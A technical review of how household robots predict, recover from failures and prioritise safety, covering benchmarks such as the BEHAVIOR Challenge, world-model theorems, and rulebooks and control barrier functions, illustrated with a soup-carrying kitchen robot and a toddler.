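The system completed 79.0% of the LIBERO-Plus tests without the extra penalty, 85.1% with four altered movements, and 87.8% with eight. This is good evidence that a policy benefits from learning which parts of the future it can affect. But when the layout changed, the full system succeeded in only 58.4% of tests, compared with 85.7% for π0.5 and 60.7% for Fast-WAM, the design it builds on. Its overall score of 87.8% is slightly above π0.5's 85.7% when every test counts equally, but π0.5 leads by 86.5% to 83.4% when each of the seven kinds of change counts equally.

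On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a simulated benchmark for robots with two arms, the pattern was reversed. *ΔWAM* reports the highest score of any system for changed layouts, 91.3%, but only 19.1% for changed camera positions, below Fast-WAM's 30.4%. A system that had learned in general how its actions affect objects should have coped with moved objects on both benchmarks, unless it had trouble locating them. The method is also limited because its predictions about altered movements come from another learned network. If that network wrongly predicts that a bowl on a wet counter will stay put, the training will neglect the bowl's movement, which is the most important thing to predict.

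### Theorems about capable agents

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, prove mathematically that, under certain conditions, an agent that copes well with enough changes must have learned what causes what.

Their agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which earns it some utility. The researchers then intervene, for example by fixing a variable's value or moving an object a set distance, and tell the agent what they changed. The agent's regret is how much less utility it can expect from its decision than from the best one. Suppose its regret is zero under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Then, in almost every environment, someone who sees only its decisions can reconstruct all the causal relations that affect its utility, including their probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors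 roughly proportional to the regret, and it may miss weak causes.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot has to choose between sliding a bowl and lifting it without seeing the counter. Sliding costs 30 points if the counter is slippery and nothing if it isn't, and lifting always costs 9. The robot should therefore slide the bowl if the chance of a slippery counter is below 30%. A tester wants to know *p*, the chance that wetting a counter makes it slippery. With probability *q* the tester oils the counter, which always makes it slippery, and otherwise wets it. The tester tells the robot the value of *q* and gradually raises it. If the robot switches from sliding to lifting when *q* reaches 12.5%, then

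0.125 + 0.875*p* = 0.30,

so *p* is 0.2. The tester has worked out the effect of an intervention from the robot's decisions, without examining its network.

No robot has been shown to meet these conditions. A robot would need low regret after interventions on every variable that affects the outcome, including friction, but π0.5 usually fails if someone moves an object 28 cm. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, which rules out nearly everything a robot does. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended. The theorem doesn't provide a method for training such an agent either. If the training data fit several causal explanations equally well, the agent can't learn which is right.

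*General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their environment. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal with up to *n* stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Someone who observes the agent's choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

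√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.3 and *δ* is 0.1, the limit is about 7 percentage points for goals of 101 stages. For the limit to fall to 0.7 points, the agent would have to manage goals of 10,001 stages.

The tester again gets the estimate by finding where the agent changes its choice, this time by varying a number *k*. The agent is set a goal that it can meet in two ways. Over a long series of pushes, the bowl can cross a line either at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and the agent must commit to one of these with its first action. If it switches when *k* is about 30 out of 100, it is behaving as if each push has a 30% chance of sending the bowl across the line.

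*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and agents that observe only part of the state. The agent must still achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also shows that testing goals with just two alternatives is enough for agents that don't act at random and can see the whole state.

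Strangely, the extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. With no time limit, it eventually takes the action in question as often as the goal requires. It needs to know the odds to make the first choice, but it may achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has.

Cifuentes notes that the result may not hold if the agent has to act quickly, and does not hold if the goals are about observations rather than the actual state. Both exceptions apply to the soup robot, because soup gets cold and a system like V-JEPA 2 receives its goal as a photograph of what the camera should see. The proofs also assume that the same action in the same state always has the same chance of each result. That holds in a kitchen only if the state includes everything relevant, such as what the people in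 the room are about to do.

### Testing prediction directly

Most robot benchmarks record whether the robot completed the task, and a robot can often do that by copying a familiar movement. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, anticipating, planning, acting and verifying, where anticipating means estimating the effects of a possible action before committing to it. Of the 64 benchmarks it examined, only five explicitly assess anticipation and only three assess verification.

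Some tests of physical prediction use video alone. In IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, a model has to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that disappears while it is behind a screen. Most models did about as well as chance, while people were nearly always right. Newer models may do better, but a model could pass such a test and still be unable to predict the result of a push, because the test only requires it to judge events that somebody else arranged.

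A robot also has to predict the results of bad actions to reject them, but skilled operators seldom demonstrate bad actions. *ΔWAM* mentions WorldSync, a 2026 project meant to correct the failures of robot world models on commands an expert would not give.

Predictions about actions that the robot decided against are also harder to check. Chen and colleagues point out that the outcome of an action is visible afterwards, but testers can compare it with the alternatives only by repeating the trial or running a simulation from the same starting point. In the kitchen, they could slide the bowl, return it to the same place on the counter, lift it, and compare both results with the robot's predictions.

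A decisive test would separate a cause from the appearance that usually goes with it. Suppose that in all the robot's experience with bowls, shiny counters are slippery and matt ones are not. Testers then give it a slippery matt counter and a shiny one that is not slippery, with a bowl 10 cm from the edge of each. On each counter, the robot may give the bowl one gentle test push. It must then predict how far the bowl would slide if released at 0.5 metres per second, and choose whether to slide or lift it. If the robot judges by shine, it will slide the bowl off the matt counter and needlessly lift it on the shiny one, but if it uses the result of the push, it should be right on both.

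The test is fair only if the robot has had some experience in which friction and shine did not go together, perhaps from pushing boxes on various floors. Otherwise its data would give it no basis for relying on the push more than the shine. The testers should also train a second robot on bowls and counters with every combination of friction and shine. If the first robot does nearly as well as the second, it has carried a causal relation over from boxes to bowls, and wider coverage of bowls can't explain its success. If it does much worse, coverage is the better explanation.

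The testers could then give the robot a false result for the push, much as Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the object positions. If the bowl moves 5 mm but the robot receives a reading of 2 cm, its prediction for the faster push should change from about 3 cm to about 13 cm. If the prediction stays the same, the robot is basing it on something other than the reading.

Success would be evidence about friction only. The testers would have to repeat the test with other hidden causes, such as how full a covered bowl is or whether its base is sticky. They should choose these causes after training ends, because a developer who knew them in advance could add suitable examples to the training data.

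## Which approach recovers best when something goes wrong?

Even a robot that correctly predicts how far a bowl will slide can drop it and need to recover. The fairest way to compare approaches would be to start every system from the same failure and count how often each one recovers. One team has done something close to this with a physical robot, for two steps of making coffee. Most other evidence comes from long simulated tasks. A robot can rarely finish these without recovering from its own mistakes, but the experimenters don't control what goes wrong.

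### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest, organised from Stanford University, in which a simulated robot does household jobs such as making microwave popcorn or putting shoes on a rack. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks, and competitors got 200 recordings of people steering the robot through each one. The robot's time limit is one and a half times the average in those recordings, which is just under nine minutes for a typical task. In 2025 the limit was twice the average.

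An attempt is a full success only if every goal condition holds at the end. The q-score gives partial credit. It is the share of goal conditions met, so a finished task scores 1. If the soup task required hot soup, a bowl on the table, a closed microwave and the carton back in the fridge, a robot that left the carton out would score 0.75 but would not have a full success. The two measures can differ widely. One 2026 system averaged a q-score of 0.84 on storing food but finished the job in only one of ten attempts. In LongAct, a test published in May 2026, the results were 59% of goals met and 16% full success.

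Neither measure counts recoveries, so a robot that never drops the bowl scores the same as one that drops it and picks it up again. The contest is also a poor test of fast reactions, because the simulation pauses while the robot computes its next action, even if a bowl is slipping from its grip. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allow one second of real time for each simulated step, or 30 seconds for each simulated second. A single reply from the robot can take up to ten minutes.

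According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the 2025 winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, scored 0.260 on 50 tasks in hidden test scenes and finished 12.4% of its attempts. The 2026 winner scored 0.683 on twice as many tasks and finished 48.2%. He and colleagues, whose team from Intellifusion came second, report the official top six:

| Team | Method | Q-score | Full success |
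|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | "Hierarchical Phys. RSI" | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (Intellifusion) | WAM | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | WAM | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | VLA with a world model, plus a reasoning model that corrects it | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | The same kind of VLA without the reasoning model | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | VLA with RSI | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The winner's label, RSI, stands for recursive self-improvement, which usually means that an AI system helps to improve itself. The label doesn't describe what the robot did after dropping something, so the contest's best score can't be credited to any of the five views.

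WAMs took second and third place, which favours the view that robots should learn to predict. But Intellifusion's WAM scored only 0.434 after training on all 100 tasks together, compared with 0.392 for a single VLA from Robot Learning Collective, and the WAM has several times as many parameters. Intellifusion raised its score to 0.613 in its own tests, mostly by training specialised versions for groups of tasks and for skills such as picking and placing, and by choosing among them for each task. The gain from specialisation is much larger than the difference between the two general networks.

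He and colleagues also calculated that full success would rise to 79.5% if they kept the best result that any of their versions achieved in each test scene. The contest forbids teams to submit such a selection, but the figure suggests that many failures were one-off mistakes in scenes where the robot could have succeeded. Some of the gain comes from differences between versions, but a robot that could recognise and undo a bad attempt would probably finish many more tasks.

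### GPT-6 Astra in control

Robot Learning Collective came ninth in 2026. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's two-part entry. The first part is the VLA that scored 0.392, which is based on π0.5 and covers all 100 tasks. On the 50 tasks from 2025, the team's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter time limit. The cause of the gain is unclear because the network had trained for longer and on 50 additional tasks, and the team had also fixed several bugs.

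The second part tested GPT-6 Astra, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on 14 tasks. Astra wrote short programs that used three tools. One returned the camera images and the state of the robot's joints, another gave each pixel's position in space, and the third moved a hand, a gripper or the base towards a target. If the movement stalled, the third tool stopped and reported how far it had got. None of the tools reported contact or force, so Astra had to judge from the images and the fingers' position whether it was holding the bowl.

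Astra practised each task in scenes that were not part of the test. It could save the scene before a difficult step, try it, check which goal conditions held, and restore the scene if the attempt failed. After several failures, it compared its movements with human demonstrations of the same step. When an attempt worked, it wrote down the commands and measurements. The team then froze the whole conversation along with the notes, and every test began from a fresh copy without the save and restore tools.

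On the 14 tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 and the VLA 0.108, which favours the view that a general reasoning model should direct the robot. It doesn't show that Astra is better at household work in general, because Larchenko and colleagues chose these tasks from 27 they had practised. They picked ones where the VLA was weak and either Astra had done better in trials or the VLA had scored about zero. Using Astra for all 14 tasks in the submission would have raised the average over 100 tasks by about 0.07, but the team ran out of time and included only 106 of the 140 Astra attempts. With those attempts, its overall score was 0.446. The team measured this score itself, as the organisers retested only the leading entries.

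The practice helped but didn't always carry over. In the last two days of preparation, the team moved Astra to practice scenes it had not seen before, and it succeeded on the first attempt in 8 of 17. In the test, Astra had trouble pouring and placing objects precisely, sometimes knocked things over, and could get stuck in a loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

The simulation also made perception unrealistically easy by giving Astra positions accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, far better than a real depth camera can manage. When an earlier version of the tools estimated positions from the images, the robot missed grasps by centimetres. Astra's attempts took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars each, compared with about 30 cents for the VLA's.

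*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) avoids the problem of selected tasks by reporting results for all 100 tasks in the contest. Astra completed 37, with one attempt at each task. A true success rate anywhere between about 28% and 47% could easily produce this result, but the score puts Astra close to the specialised systems that came second and third. According to He and colleagues, this approach takes over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (fragments of words or images) per task, including preparation from human demonstrations.

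RoboHarness, the geometric interface of Qu and colleagues, averaged 0.445 on the first ten tasks of the 2025 contest, with only five runs of each task. Scores also vary greatly between tasks. Among these ten, the system that came fourth in 2026 scored 1.0 for turning on a radio and 0.19 for canning meat. Because RoboHarness relied on hand-written prompts, its result is better evidence for a general model combined with human planning than for a general model alone.

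The contest provides less evidence about explicit planning, because none of the top six was listed as a planner. A separate project, also called RoboHarness, comes closer to testing it. A reasoning model switched between π0.5 and a program that plans both the order of actions and the arm's movements. According to He and colleagues, the system finished 43.3% of its attempts at six selected tasks. That is respectable for a combined approach, but it can't be compared with the leaderboard because the tasks were chosen in advance.

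### Getting back on track without finishing

Before putting Astra in charge of whole tasks, Larchenko and colleagues tried using it only when the robot got stuck. The VLA controlled the robot while a second reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, watched one camera frame per second. If the robot made no progress, for example because it kept missing the same grasp, Sol wrote a description of how to recover. Astra then took over for up to 30 simulated seconds before handing control back. Astra could take over at most three times per attempt.

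The researchers found no improvement that they could attribute to the rescues. In eight trials of attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, the combined system scored zero, the same as the VLA alone. After each rescue, the VLA still had to attempt the precise step it couldn't do. Yet when the researchers turned the VLA's failures into separate 15- to 30-second exercises, such as grasping a dropped object, Astra solved every one they tried.

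The fourth-placed system, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, keeps the VLA in control but changes its movements directly. A reasoning model reviews a failure, requests evidence such as object positions, and suggests a correction. A small network called an adapter combines the suggestion with this evidence, a record of recent movements, and the VLA's next planned movement. It then adjusts the VLA's calculations so the next attempt differs from the last.

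The researchers compared three ways of passing on the correction in 12 simulated tasks. The table covers the attempts in which the system detected a problem:

| How the correction reaches the robot | Problem fixed | Next step completed soon afterwards | Whole task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| New written instruction to the VLA | 46% | 25% | 39% |
| Calculated movement of the hand | 52% | 29% | 45% |
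| Learned adapter | 55% | 34% | 44% |

The new instruction did worst, which is understandable if a VLA often acts on what it sees and pays little attention to wording. A geometric calculation of the kind planners use was about as good as the adapter's learned correction for finishing the task, although the adapter fixed slightly more of the immediate problems. Each percentage is based on roughly 70 attempts, so the difference between 45% and 44% is about two attempts.

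The whole correction system raised full success from 40.6% to 45.4% on the contest's public scenes, but only from 30.9% to 32.0% on the hidden ones. For the hidden scenes, the researchers had to use a much smaller reasoning model, with 2 billion parameters instead of 27 billion, and it sometimes interrupted the robot when nothing was wrong. This may explain why the correction system added so little, but it can't explain why the VLA without any reasoning model dropped from 40.6% to 30.9%. For the public test, the researchers had used earlier results to choose a version of the VLA for each task, and those versions may have suited the public scenes better than new ones. Intellifusion's score was almost the same on both sets.

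### A coffee robot that misses its grasp

The same researchers also ran the best available comparison on a physical robot. It makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes, and they studied two steps at which it sometimes misses its grasp. In one, it takes a filter from a rack and sets it on the rim of a cup. In the other, it removes the filter and drops it into a container. After a missed grasp, the robot moved back to an earlier position, and either the VLA tried again unaided or the adapter adjusted its movements:

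| Step | VLA tries again | VLA with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from rack to cup | 14 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Filter from cup to container | 8 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The VLA most likely recovered poorly because it repeated itself. After moving back, it saw almost the same scene and probably made almost the same movement. These were also situations in which it had already failed once. Calculations of how much repairs help assume that another attempt has a reasonable chance of success, but here that was true only when something changed between attempts.

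The adapter's input included up to 64 recorded changes in the robot's state, so the next movement could depend on how the last one had failed. The researchers trained it on recordings of corrections and left the VLA unchanged. This favours the view that robots should learn from experience, provided that the experience includes failures. But the researchers tested their own system on two steps where they already knew what tended to go wrong, so the test doesn't show how the adapter would handle a new kind of failure. They also didn't start a planner or a general reasoning model from the same missed grasps, so the test doesn't show that a learned correction is better than either.

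In simulated tests, the robot finished 52.5% of its attempts at the 12 tasks with the full adapter. With only the latest entry left in the record of past movements, it finished 44.2%, not much better than the 41.7% it managed without an adapter. It finished 43.3% when the written correction was removed together with the information about the task and the objects' positions. The robot seems to need both a record of its recent movements and guidance on what to do differently.

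Memory and prediction also seemed to help the physical robot before any correction. In 12 tabletop jobs, such as cutting a cucumber and opening a parcel, success rose from 40% to 47% when the researchers added a network that predicts a summary of future images. It rose to 54% when the policy received six recent frames instead of two. Each figure comes from 240 attempts. The versions also differed in other details of training, so these gains support the view that robots should learn to predict, but they do not prove that prediction caused the improvement.

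Robot Learning Collective had less success with recovery data. Scripted recoveries raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. For setting up a coffee station, 70 recoveries steered by people raised the average q-score from 0.267 to 0.367, which could have been chance. Preparing such data for 100 tasks took too long. The final VLA, which trained on none of it, still tried to recover more often than the 2025 version. For example, it picked up a beetroot it had dropped. Larchenko and colleagues attribute the increase in attempts to the wider range of tasks, which supplied movements the robot could use after a mistake.

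### Changes made on purpose

In the coffee trials and the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the robot mostly deals with problems it caused itself. DynamicEnvPlan, a test from August 2026, instead changes the situation while an agent carries out its plan. Claude Opus 4.6, a general reasoning model from Anthropic, and a small model trained on examples of recovery each finished 76% of the 21 test cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.36 on recovery and the small model scored 0.69.

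Both results can be true because an agent can reach the goal without handling the change well. Suppose someone takes the soup bowl. One robot might return to the empty shelf several times and search every cupboard before it finds a mug, while another goes straight to the mugs. Both eventually serve hot soup. A change may also not affect the rest of the plan, so the agent finishes without having to recover.

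The difference in recovery scores favours training on recoveries, even for a model much smaller than its rival. The equal completion rates are weaker evidence. With only 21 cases, an observed rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 89%, so one model could be considerably better at finishing. The recovery score is more relevant than the completion rate for a robot carrying hot soup, because it has little time for detours.

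### Planning, perception and grasping

Knowing which part of the system usually fails helps in choosing a method of recovery. Larchenko and colleagues labelled the failures of their 2025 and 2026 policies on ten tasks. Poor dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, caused by far the most failures, about 30 failed attempts in each year. Mistakes in the order of steps, such as trying to open the fridge with both hands full, fell from 13 to about 7. More training, better labels for the stages of a task and cleaner recordings may all have contributed, so a robot can apparently improve its sequencing without an explicit planner.

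Fewer attempts ended early because of a wrong step or a fall, so more of them reached the difficult grasps. This may be why the number of dexterity failures didn't drop even though full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%. The researchers also noticed better recovery from slips, which the labels don't measure.

The labels don't separate perception from grasping either. If the robot misjudges where the rim of the bowl is, it misses the grasp, and an observer sees what looks like a grasping error. Astra's early failures looked like poor dexterity until the team supplied exact depths, which showed that the problem was in estimating positions from images. In the TiPToP trials, where separate programs handled each part, grasping caused over half of the failures and the planner caused very few.

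Learned policies sometimes fail because they can't adapt to a change in the scene. The 2025 policy scored 0.757 at cooking bacon, but its successor scored zero. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, 41 centimetres below its position in every demonstration. The successor also failed in the other three scenes, so the lower shelf doesn't explain every failure. A planner that measures the tray's position would not need a demonstration at that height, though the arm would still have to reach it.

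*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models in control of a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model in the BEHAVIOR tests, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together left only five dishes in the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Deciding to put a plate in a rack takes little reasoning, so these failures probably come from problems with perception and movement.

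For a missed grasp at a familiar step, learned correction therefore has the best evidence, since it worked on a physical robot and made a very large difference. For an unfamiliar problem that allows minutes of thought, the Astra results favour a general reasoning model, as long as it receives accurate positions and has a controller that can carry out its decisions. None of these tests shows how well a robot recovers when it can ask a person for help. The Shanghai team counted every human takeover as a failure, although calling someone over may be the best response when a robot in a real kitchen can't hold a bowl.

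## How should a robot reorder its sub-tasks when someone could be hurt?

A robot carrying hot soup when a toddler walks in may not have time to call someone over, as it would if it were only struggling to grip a bowl. Suppose the robot is halfway between the microwave and the table with a full bowl when a toddler comes through the door 2.5 metres away and heads for it at half a metre per second. Behind the robot, a pan of milk will boil over in about 20 seconds. The toddler's father is in the next room.

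If the robot stands still, the toddler reaches it in five seconds. Before then it has to detect her, estimate her speed and direction, and recognize that the soup is hot enough to scald. It also has to notice the pan and find a clear place for the bowl out of her reach. Serving the soup and wiping the counter can wait, because at worst the delay would leave lunch lukewarm.

Some steps are more dangerous half done than finished or never started:

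| Half-finished step | Danger if the robot stops there | How to leave it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the bowl | The toddler pulls at the bowl or bumps the robot | Put the bowl at the back of the counter |
| Heating the milk | The pan boils over | Turn off the hob |
| Taking a spoon from a drawer with knives in it | The toddler reaches into the drawer | Shut the drawer |
| Running the microwave | Little, because it switches itself off | Leave it running |

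The robot needs a way to set priorities. Its designers can score every outcome by how bad it would be, rank safety above everything else, or leave the decision to a reasoning model.

### Weighted costs

If carrying on to the table is worth 1 unit and has a 3% chance of injuring the toddler, its expected value is

1 − 0.03*w*,

where *w* is the number of units the designer assigns to an injury. With a weight of 10 the value is 0.7, so the robot continues. With a weight of 100 it is −2, so the robot stops. The decision changes at a weight of about 33.

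This method suits planners that already add up penalties, and it lets a robot accept trivial risks, which it must do to heat anything. But if one unit is the benefit of serving lunch a minute sooner, a weight of 100 makes scalding a child no worse than serving lunch 100 minutes late. A weight of a million would be easier to defend, but the robot would then have to stop whenever the chance of injury exceeded one in a million, a probability far too small for it to estimate from camera images.

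Errors in the risk estimate also matter at ordinary weights. With a weight of 100, the robot should stop at any risk above 1%, so if it estimates the risk at 0.8% when it is actually 3%, it will continue when it should stop.

Adding up benefits causes a further problem. If four people are waiting for the soup, carrying on might be worth 4 units. With a weight of 100, the expected value is then 4 − 3 = 1, so the robot continues. The danger to the toddler is the same as before, and she bears all of the risk without getting any soup.

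### Strict ranking

A strict ranking rules out such trades. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *y* violates more than *x* does.

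If the rules form a single ranked list, the robot compares outcomes on the top rule and turns to the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. With human safety at the top, no number of hungry people can justify extra risk to the toddler.

The scores are graded, so a robot can still use the rules to choose between actions when some violation is unavoidable. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a car that can't avoid hitting someone can still lower its score a lot by braking first. The soup robot could score the amount of soup that lands on a person, with hotter soup counting for more.

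A robot that ranks its rules strictly can come to a standstill in practice when every option carries some risk. Formally, a rulebook always gives it a choice, because Censi and colleagues treat no option as infeasible and require the car to choose the least catastrophic one. But that choice may be to stand still. Suppose that standing still has a 0.10% chance of hurting somebody and driving to the table has a 0.11% chance. The robot stands still because the top rule favors the lower risk, so the rule about serving lunch never affects the decision, and the result will probably be the same a minute later.

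A threshold solves this problem. For passing a stationary vehicle, Censi and colleagues use the score

max(0, *C*₀ − distance),

so any gap wider than *C*₀ counts as full compliance and lower-ranked rules can decide. Similarly, a rule that ignored injury risks below 0.2% would let the soup robot serve lunch. But someone has to choose the 0.2%, and that choice is a trade between safety and lunch, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

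The order of the rules can also lead a car into a faster collision. In one experiment, the researchers made a car's planner register the sudden appearance of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed about 12.9 metres to stop at the permitted braking rate. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake before hitting the vehicle there. When the planner gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault over those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with a vehicle coming the wrong way.

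A household robot's rules could have the same flaw. If "do not cause a burn" ranks above "prevent a burn", the robot may leave the pan to boil over beside the toddler because moving it could spill the milk.

nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Apart from human safety at the top, they regard the order of the groups as open for discussion. They want public debate and regulation, instead of engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. For kitchens there isn't even a highway code to start from.

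### Judgement by a reasoning model

A reasoning model can consider facts that no rule covers. It might infer that a toddler will reach for a steaming bowl at the edge of a counter, that milk rises quickly once it starts to boil, and that her father could be there in a few seconds if the robot called him.

Designers can guide this judgement with written principles. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a method in which AI models write these principles from examples of undesirable situations and then amend them automatically. The researchers prefer this to a few abstract laws like those in Isaac Asimov's stories.

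The main objection is that nobody can guarantee the result. Lima and colleagues' robot occasionally broke safety rules that its prompt stated several times. Testing can only put a limit on how often this happens. If a model handles *n* independent test cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate *p* comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

To show that the model fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, testers need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a failure. The cases have to resemble real emergencies, and the testers should start again whenever someone changes the model or its prompt. A reasoning model can also take several seconds to reply, which may be too long when the toddler will arrive in five seconds.

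### Control barrier functions

Something faster therefore has to keep the robot at a safe distance while a slower system decides what to do. Control engineers often use a control barrier function for this. The designer chooses a function *h(x)* of the state *x* that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The controller keeps *h* at or above zero by requiring

*dh/dt* ≥ −*αh*.

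Here *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. The robot can move freely when it is far from the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the toddler. Then *h* is the distance minus 0.5 metres. If *α* is 1 per second and the toddler is standing still, the inequality sets these limits:

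| Distance to the toddler | *h* | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

A robot that starts at 1.5 metres and always drives at the limit will be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.64 metres after two, and it will never get closer than half a metre.

To apply the limit, a program takes the movement the policy or planner requested and finds the closest one that satisfies the inequality. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes such filters as plug-and-play because they work with any policy. Unlike most other methods, they also come with mathematical proofs of safety, but the proofs hold only if the model of the robot and its surroundings is accurate.

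The toddler's own movement is harder to account for. If she is 0.8 metres away and walking towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the gap must not close faster than 0.3 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.2 metres per second. If a cupboard is behind it, no movement satisfies the inequality and the guarantee no longer holds.

The filter also protects only what *h* measures, and here *h* does not include the soup. At 1.5 metres, a robot driving at the limit has to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which tilts the surface of the soup by about 6 degrees. In a bowl 16 cm wide, the soup rises about 8 mm at the front edge, and further if it sloshes, so a very full bowl would spill towards the toddler.

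A hob left on doesn't change the distance to anyone, so the robot could satisfy the inequality while the milk boils over. A designer could add another function for the temperature of the milk, but would have to anticipate every such danger, which is the qualification problem again. Kim and colleagues describe recent systems in which a vision-language model formulates the functions from camera images. These systems can cover more dangers, but only those the model recognises.

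### Adjusting an action or revising the task

Kim and colleagues distinguish between adjusting an action and revising the task. If the current sub-task, the order and the timing still make sense, the robot only has to change its next movement. When the toddler crosses the far side of the kitchen, the robot can slow down or steer round her and carry on to the table. If the order or timing no longer fits, the robot needs a new plan. Carrying the bowl more carefully won't help if the robot now has to turn off the hob before it serves the soup.

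A new plan may not be enough either. If the soup is already on the floor, the robot has to keep people off the wet patch and clean it up before it can continue. Handing over to a person leaves the robot with the least autonomy, but Kim and colleagues consider it the most reliable response once the robot can no longer justify acting alone. It is hard to know when to hand over, because an unsafe course of action often looks reasonable until it is too late for anyone to step in.

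The robot also has to check the scene often enough. Yu and colleagues' system compares the scene with its stored examples only before each sub-task, so it might not detect the toddler until after it has delivered the bowl. Kim and colleagues mention another method that interrupts the current action and replans as soon as it detects a violated constraint, which would suit this case better.

### A procedure for the kitchen

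A robot could combine these methods as follows:

1. Watch for possible harm all the time, including during movements, and slow down on weak evidence.
2. Make the present step safe by going to the nearest point at which the robot can leave it unattended.
3. Rank the remaining dangers by severity, likelihood and the time left to prevent them.
4. Act on the most urgent danger, and call a person if there isn't time to deal with them all.
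5. Recheck the scene after each action and rank the dangers again if anything has changed.
6. Resume the task when the area has stayed clear for several seconds.

Suppose the robot needs three seconds to put the bowl at the back of the counter and five to reach the hob and turn it off. If it starts with the bowl, the soup is out of reach two seconds before the toddler arrives. The hob is off after eight seconds, with 12 to spare. If it starts with the hob, it is still holding the soup when she gets there. Putting the bowl down first prevents both accidents, so the robot doesn't have to decide which would be worse.

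If the milk is going to boil over in seven seconds, neither order meets both deadlines. Scalding a toddler is worse than spilling milk on a hob, so the robot still deals with the bowl first and calls the father to handle the pan. The order could change if the toddler were standing next to the hob, because the milk could then scald her too. A reasoning model is well suited to noticing that difference, and it should then apply the rule about human safety to the milk instead of the rule about mess.

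Rechecking matters because actions don't always remove the danger. An electric ring stays hot after the robot turns it off, so the milk may keep rising. The robot might have to slide the pan aside, but it should do so only while the toddler is well away from the pan.

When the toddler has gone, the bowl is on the counter instead of in the robot's hand, and the soup may have cooled. A robot with PLANEX's kernels would look for the latest step whose conditions still hold, then pick up the bowl or reheat the soup. Agents can also learn to resume after a change. In *From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training that included recoveries more than doubled a small model's success rate on the paper's DynamicEnvPlan test.

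### False alarms and harmful stops

This procedure works badly if the robot keeps detecting children who aren't there. Suppose a toddler crosses the robot's path on 50 of 10,000 trips. A detector that notices 99% of the crossings but raises a false alarm on 2% of the other trips produces about 50 true alarms and 199 false ones. Four out of five interruptions are unnecessary, and the family may switch the detector off.

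A stricter detector might raise false alarms on just 0.2% of trips but detect only 90% of the crossings. That would cut the false alarms to about 20, but the robot would miss five crossings instead of at most one. A better compromise is to match the response to the evidence. Slowing down barely disrupts the task, so the robot can slow down whenever something might be a child, and put down the bowl only when the evidence is stronger.

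A toddler who wanders in and out could also stop lunch from ever being served. Waiting until the toddler has been gone for several seconds keeps the robot from picking up the bowl too soon, but it makes this problem worse. After two or three interruptions, the robot should probably ask an adult to take the soup to the table.

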